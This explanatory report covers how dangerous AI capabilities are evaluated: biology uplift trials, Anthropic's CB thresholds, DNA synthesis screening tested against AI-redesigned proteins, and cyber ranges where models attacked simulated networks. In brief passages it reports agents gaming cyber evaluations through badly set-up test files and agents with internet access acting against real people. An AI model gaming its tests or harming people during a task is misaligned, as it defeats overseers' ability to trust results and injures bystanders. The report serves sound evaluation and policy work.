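Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. The trial's results may mean that a chatbot can't supply this knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Hong's team also suggests that novices didn't know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next.

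The AI's advice was often wrong, however. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at a stage in which participants choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which requires no manual skill.

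In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had also ordered wrong ones, which they then used. By the new count, only 29 people began the practical work with a combination and method that could succeed. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on stage was 41%, compared with about 21% based on the original figures.

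That makes poor hands-on skill a less complete explanation. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with, as well as better advised. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift. That is plausible, but the correctness of a model's advice is again only a proxy for what people can do in a laboratory, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

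The METR researcher would like a trial every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as developing a major written test, but it took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it ran. Each trial could check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do, and developers would use those tests for releases in between. The scheme depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial shows a greater risk, which is impossible once they have released a model's weights.

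In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

A developer has to decide what to release before such trials produce results. Anthropic bases this decision on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the policy, adds that the weapon must have the potential for catastrophic damage, that the help must be significant, and that it extends to obtaining and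 deploying the weapon as well as creating it.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it by functionally replacing the rare expert talent that, in Anthropic's view, limits their development.

Over the past eighteen months, Anthropic has judged its newer models to be closer to these thresholds. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System card* for the model (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). In spring 2026 the company thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It assessed Mythos Preview with most of the methods described above: expert red teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests.

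In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1 in September. It offers direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. Anthropic also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

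Treating a model as CB-1 is a decision about safeguards, which Anthropic can make without proof that novices succeed in a laboratory. The decision therefore doesn't contradict the Active Site result, and that result came from older models.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet. A model that greatly speeds up a capable team without replacing its best scientist might have crossed the old threshold but would fall short of the new one. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that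 case, so an auditor should ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

Outside groups have confirmed little of this. METR's external testing of Mythos 5 supported Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, but that conclusion doesn't concern biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory procedures for making viruses and bacteria. That is consistent with the CB-1 verdicts, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow the procedures. No outside group appears to have repeated the tests behind the CB-2 verdicts. Repeating them would require a model without safeguards and Anthropic's own test materials.

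### Precaution and the remaining barriers

People who doubt that chatbots have changed the risk much tend to cite intent first. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, notes that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a lethal biological weapon. They would also need materials, which the Active Site trial supplied to its participants. Checks on DNA orders are meant to make some of these materials harder to get. SFist reports that even specialists who worry about AI say an attack would take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

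The case for precaution starts from the same gap between motive and skill, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears AI could close by giving expert help to malicious people of average ability. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026) that the gap is narrower than it looks. They say a person can learn basic techniques within days from a teacher or within weeks alone, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic techniques.

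The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But this result also weakens the argument that AI is the deciding factor. If people can learn the basic techniques from videos, a chatbot adds little to the danger. AI matters more if most attackers are stopped by a lack of skilled judgement. The troubleshooting scores suggest that models now have some of that judgement, but the trial suggests that novices in 2025 could not make much use of it.

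Developers have a reason to act before this is settled. The METR researcher points out that filters against misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show they are needed will not have them ready. But filters that block a would-be attacker also refuse some legitimate scientists, and several researchers have warned that tighter limits could slow medical work. Giving vetted laboratories fuller access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1, reduces this problem without opening the same capabilities to everyone.

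There is much less public evidence about trained attackers. Trials with expert teams are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Yet Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced attackers, who would need far less help than the novices in Active Site's laboratory.

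## How are biological design tools and DNA orders checked?

Biological design tools predict or design biological molecules, and may be more useful to trained attackers than chatbots. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. A researcher can give a design tool a target shape, such as one that sticks to a flu virus, and receive an amino acid sequence that might fold into it. To make the protein, she needs DNA that encodes the sequence. Laboratories commonly order this DNA from a specialist company.

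Auditors can therefore look for danger in two places: the tool that produces the design, and the order for the DNA.

### Why the tests for chatbots don't fit

Tests of AI assistants mostly measure whether a model's advice helps someone with little training. A biological design tool outputs a sequence or a structure rather than advice, and a person needs training even to ask for the right one. Testing a design tool in a trial like Active Site's would therefore mainly measure how well novices cope with specialist software.

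Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent may help a user choose a biological design tool, run it and interpret the results. According to evaluations it cites, agents can already manage the first steps with several tools. An auditor who tests the agent and the design tool separately could miss what a novice can do with both together.

Designs are also harder to grade than exam answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make a new molecule and test it to learn whether it has any practical effect. Testing a dangerous design would itself be dangerous.

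The developers also differ, since many design tools come from university groups that publish the weights. Rosetta Commons' *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* (2024) describes a consortium of contributors to Rosetta, a suite of protein design software. An auditor may find no safety team to interview and no customer records.

### What an assessor can examine

Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that what a model can do is closely tied to the kind of data it learns from, so the training data is a natural place to start. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, tried to exclude viruses known to infect humans. An assessor can search the data for any that remain, then test whether the model is worse at predicting the excluded material.

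An exclusion that passes both checks may still fail once other people have the weights. Researchers later got round Evo 2's exclusion by training the model further, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Auditors of an open-weight tool should therefore try this under controlled conditions and report how much data, skill and computing it took. An exclusion that takes a specialist team and rare data to undo still keeps most people out, unlike one that a student can undo in an afternoon.

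Assessors can test whether a tool's designs work by using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested AI-redesigned versions of such proteins in the laboratory. If a tool can't redesign a harmless protein without destroying its function, it will probably do poorly with a toxin too, though that depends on how similar the two proteins are.

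A developer that runs a biological design tool on its own servers can check who is using it and screen their requests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has developed a way to screen requests to protein design tools. But someone with a downloaded copy of a tool can usually remove the screening, so an assessor needs to know whether the weights are public before counting it as a strong safeguard.

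The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards. It also rates 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. The survey covers only part of the field, as Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models. The open release of most high-risk tools is more worrying than the low share of tools with safeguards, because some tools, such as models that count cells in microscope images, need no safeguards against bioterrorism.

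### What the tools can and cannot do

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed biological design tools in March 2025. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks. It concluded that the tools could already help to design fairly simple things, such as individual toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. A toxin is a single molecule, whereas a virus has to enter cells, copy itself and spread. According to a commentary of the same title, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the models of the time could not accurately predict how a pathogen causes disease.

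Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues also reviewed the evidence on chatbots and biological tools and found the research immature. Some of them work for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies with a stake in how governments see the risk, but the Academies made a similar criticism of the evidence.

The Academies' assessment could quickly go out of date if better data appeared. Biologists have plenty of data on the sequences and structures of molecules but less on what those molecules do. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies this shortage as a barrier to more capable models.

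### Whether to restrict data and models

If functional data are the bottleneck, controlling the most dangerous data could slow the development of the most dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, RAND recommended protecting biological datasets and tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The Evo 2 case supports controls on the data themselves, because a developer gains little by leaving out viral genomes that anyone can download and add back.

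Restricting biological design tools would set back some medical research. Researchers have used protein design to make molecules that bind to influenza and to the virus that causes COVID-19, which could lead to new treatments, according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*. Tools trained on little data about human viruses would probably be worse at designing such molecules. Open models also let scientists repeat and build on each other's work without asking permission, and a vetting system could easily favour rich, well-known institutions over small ones.

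*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the National Academies preferred an "if-then" approach over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. A particular development, such as a new dataset, would trigger a particular response. This only works if somebody is watching for such developments. The US government has so far left most computational research unrestricted. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk biology does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, according to the Congressional Research Service.

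Narrow limits on new functional data about the most dangerous pathogens are easier to defend than general limits on design tools, because they would affect fewer researchers and could take effect before the data became public.

### Screening DNA orders

A design made with any tool stays on a computer until someone makes the DNA. In synthesis screening, DNA providers check orders and customers before producing genetic material. Companies began using screening software in the years after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

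Screening software compares each DNA order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes this review in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

Screening DNA orders doesn't require cooperation from the design tool's developer, and it still works when the tool's weights are public. But most screening software checks for similarity to known threats, and a design tool can produce a protein that looks unfamiliar and may still function like a known threat.

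### The test of screening software in *Science*

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious this weakness was. The project began at Microsoft in 2023 and grew to include DNA companies and makers of screening software. The researchers used openly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the designs through the screening tools that DNA companies use. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the redesign to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but may keep the meaning.

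At first, the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins, and thousands of variants passed. The software makers then updated the tools, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work. Those variants matter most because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But the researchers used computer predictions to identify these variants and did not make the toxins, so the study can't show how many real threats the old software would have missed.

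The team treated the flaw much like a newly discovered software vulnerability. They consulted Microsoft's security staff, borrowed a procedure from computer emergency response teams, and worked on a fix before publishing.

Publication was harder. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The solution was a tiered system, the first *Science* had used, in which a non-profit decides how much each applicant may see. This lets other researchers check the work without making the sensitive details public, but it depends heavily on whoever controls access. For a later study by the same team, applicants must go through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which employs one of the study's authors.

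### Shorter pieces and false alarms

The later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the updated software would still recognise a redesigned protein if a customer ordered its DNA in short pieces. The pieces ranged from 25 to 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The researchers cut up the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern, nearly all of them AI redesigns, and for 1,036 harmless ones. They counted a protein as detected if the software flagged at least one of its pieces.

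Two of the four tools worked about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole designs. The third tool missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better.

The researchers summarised both kinds of error with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

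TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. With 50-nucleotide pieces, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. In a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that got 75 of each right would score 0.5, and one that got 90 of each right would score 0.8. (The real test had about five times as many dangerous sequences as harmless ones, so those percentages are only a rough guide.)

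Nearly all real DNA orders are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a company receives 10,000 orders and only one is dangerous, a tool that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless orders leaves staff with about 500 harmless orders to investigate, and they may start to approve flagged orders too quickly. An audit should therefore examine what happens after an alarm, as well as how often the software raises one.

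The result is also limited because the researchers included only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole. They therefore tested whether cutting up a design hides it from the tools, not how many whole designs the tools miss.

The laboratory work with harmless proteins is more reassuring. Wittmann and colleagues summarise it as suggesting that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and differs enough to evade updated software. They still expect screening by similarity to become less effective as design tools improve.

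The proposed replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case. None of the early versions is ready for use, according to Wittmann and colleagues, and a very short piece of DNA may not contain enough information to reveal its purpose. In that case, companies would have to consider the customer, the rest of the order, and orders placed with other companies.

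### The rules on screening

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that replaces its 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that screening works | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies the software and red-teams suppliers |
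| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |

Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

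Government testing is an improvement on taking a supplier's word, but the policy has gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, worries that someone could spread an order for very short pieces of DNA across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover many machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Both spoke to *Science*, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the magazine's report in Chinese. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money.

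Much of the industry wants a law that requires every company to screen, because a company that skips screening can undercut one that pays for it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills are before both houses of Congress. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

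Other governments are working on rules too. The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also discusses efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

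None of this is an audit of the design tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the people who build the models.

Auditors of DNA suppliers also have to decide how much to publish. Customers need a public list of certified suppliers, but a detailed account of which suppliers failed the tests, and how, would show an attacker where to order. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

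## How is the ability to attack computer systems tested?

Testers of cyber risk can build a network of computers that nobody depends on, give an AI agent a goal and let it attack. Testers of biological risk have to use stand-ins, because they can't let a model help build a real pathogen. The results of a cyber test come closer to the real hazard than an exam score does, but they depend on how the testers built the network and where they let the agent start.

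### From single puzzles to real software

The simplest tests come from hacking competitions called capture the flag. Organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and players prove they have found it by submitting the text. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can run hundreds of puzzles cheaply. Most puzzles test a single skill.

In early 2024 the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A year later, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between people and AI agents. The AI teams did about as well as 403 human teams on the easy puzzles, solving 19 of 20, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security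 agents* (2025). People did far better on the last challenges, which took several steps.

Other tests concern exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on one of these tests, ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data, but in either case the 39% is more useful to an auditor than the 100%.

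The security company Irregular tests models at three levels of realism. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In full attack scenarios, where a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July.

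The most realistic level uses real software and hardware, in which the model has to find flaws that nobody has reported.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra clearly outperformed Sol, but the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for AI models. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. An auditor who reads that a model "fails at hard tasks" therefore needs to know whether those tasks were hard for people or for AI models.

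### What a cyber range adds

A real intruder usually has to get through several computers to reach anything valuable. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can do this. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks of computers, services and weaknesses, arranged into a chain of attack steps. An agent has to work out where it is in the network, choose what to try, remember what it has learned over many hours and recover from dead ends.

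Early agents could often identify the right steps but couldn't carry them out reliably. In experiments with Carnegie Mellon University, Anthropic tested its Claude models on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. At first, Claude and other leading models needed a custom toolkit, which turned their general instructions into exact commands, to succeed completely. An auditor should report any such toolkit with the score, because the score measures the model and the toolkit together.

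### How testers score a run

Before a run, testers have to decide what access the agent starts with. If it starts inside the network, the test doesn't cover breaking in from the internet, which may be the hardest part of some attacks. Testers also need a goal that a computer can check, such as finding a particular password.

If the agent doesn't reach the goal, testers can count the steps it completed. For their threshold, Anterola and colleagues used a 32-step attack that AISI calls The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, it has nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to a full takeover of the network. The steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them isn't necessarily halfway to success. If a model gets stuck early, its ability to do the later steps remains untested. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's industrial range because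 it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Testers also limit each run, usually by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

The cost of a success depends on how often the model fails. If a run costs $100 on average and 30% of runs succeed, each success costs about $333 (100 ÷ 0.3). An attacker can therefore spend less per success with a model that costs more per run, if it succeeds often enough.

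The meaning of the result depends heavily on which defences the network has and whether the model's own safeguards are on.

Here is how AISI set up its two main office-network ranges.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small company, weakly defended | Small research company, strongly defended |
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Intended starting point | Inside the network | Outside, with no login |
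| Goal | Full takeover | An administrator's credential for the research systems |
| Defences during the run | No active defenders | Automated protection, but no security team |

Testers also need to check how an agent reached the goal, because an automatic marker may record a success when the agent found the answer in a badly set up test file and did not break into the network. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

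### The Last Ones

In its first study of cyber ranges, AISI tested seven models on two ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, finishing 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

The increase from three runs to six could easily be luck. A standard statistical test for small samples gives a more than one-in-three chance that two equally good models would differ by at least this much. All these successes also came on an undefended network, after AISI had given the models a way in.

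AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of narrower tasks. It compares the models with human experts and estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

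Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new, faster trend, partly because the two models completed nearly all of its tasks. When that happens, testers can only say that a model's horizon is longer than their longest tasks. AISI's February estimate also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on the ranges. It later found that raising such limits changes both models' scores and how fast they appear to improve. The doubling times are good evidence of rapid progress but a weak basis for predicting what a model will be able to do on a particular date.

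### Zero Energy

AISI built a series of harder ranges after April. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted traffic between its computers.

The main change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Success on a planted route may only show that a model can follow a route that somebody prepared. To succeed on Zero Energy, a model has to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know about,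 as a real attacker would.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it.

| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
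| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run were counted as a failure, 11 successes in 12 runs would still indicate a true success rate of at least about 66%. These results are much more certain than those for The Last Ones, but the success rate applies only to this network.

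GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage at public prices. A real attacker would also have to spend time and money on other things, such as finding a target and avoiding detection.

AISI gave the models the goal and no hints. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

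### What the simulation left out

The most serious flaw in the test was a mistake in the range's router. It let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The models still had no logins, but AISI says they in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The runs therefore can't show whether the models would have got in from outside. If they could break in only one time in ten, the whole attack would succeed about 10% of the time, even if every later step worked.

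The result still has some value despite the mistake. Real networks contain mistakes too, and AISI's own review had missed this one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the easier start does not explain the difference between the models. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from both inside and outside the network.

Software on Zero Energy's computers could block some attacks automatically, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to them. A team that noticed the intrusion might have disconnected the affected computers within minutes. The test therefore didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection or work faster than a security team.

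AISI turned off some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly with its layers of virtual machines. Credential Guard protects login secrets, and the models' goal was to obtain one, so turning it off may have left open routes that would otherwise have been closed. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services and no real users. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, so the result may not carry over to them. It's hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack. The models would face different defences in the cloud, but real companies also have forgotten old machines and careless staff, which Zero Energy lacked.

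The models' own safeguards were also off. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections. OpenAI's point about the product is fair, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) makes the same distinction in its abstract and doesn't claim that AISI tested the public version.

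The task was also harder because AISI turned the internet off, so the models couldn't look anything up. Earlier in the year, AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which was the main question in the biological trials.

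AISI therefore calls its results a minimum. They are a minimum for what the models can do on this network, since more help could only improve their performance. But the models might succeed less often against real companies, where an alert security team could stop them every time.

### How the National Cyber Security Centre reads the result

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), arguing that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But he warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

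Most importantly, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This goes further than the test itself, but Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and the NCSC knows from its own work how weak those can be. The claim is also modest, because "some share" could be quite small.

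Haigh advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also says they should remove unnecessary internet connections, fix flaws within hours rather than days, and disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but thinks it has become more urgent.

Haigh also expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. AISI was more cautious about this lag in July. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI had found two open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but warned that this result could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by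 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's forecast is a sensible basis for planning, but the gap could widen.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to sort its models by cyber ability and decide which protections they need. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

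According to OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and in September it designated the model Critical in its account of the path to Astra. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also puts GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical.

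The public evidence for the second route is fairly strong. On Zero Energy, both Astra models received only a goal, devised their own approach and succeeded against a hardened network. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI's findings support OpenAI's rating. A sceptic could reply that a simulated company with no security team isn't a well-defended target, and that the models didn't carry out a complete attack because they began partly inside.

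The evidence for the first route is weaker. In Irregular's tests, Astra could often find new flaws in real products, but it solved none of the Elite challenges. The definition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence has to be before a target is "hardened", so auditors have to decide.

OpenAI was still right to treat the model as Critical, because the first proof that it could succeed against real, defended organisations might have been an attack. But the rating was a precaution rather than a measured result, so an auditor should record which of the two routes the evidence supports.

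### What auditors can measure about defence

An agent that can find a way into a network can also look for one on the owner's behalf. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that AI models were finding flaws in British government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes work to apply such models across the public sector. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains that the models can help strengthen systems and detect threats. AISI has used them to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, of the kind that later affected Zero Energy.

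Officials' accounts don't show how many flaws the models missed. To measure that, testers can plant flaws and count how many the AI system finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in a contest that ended in August 2025. The seven finalist teams' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37%.

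That is impressive, but it still left 27 planted flaws open, and an attacker may need only one. The totals combine the work of seven teams, so a company that uses one of the systems should probably expect it to find fewer flaws.

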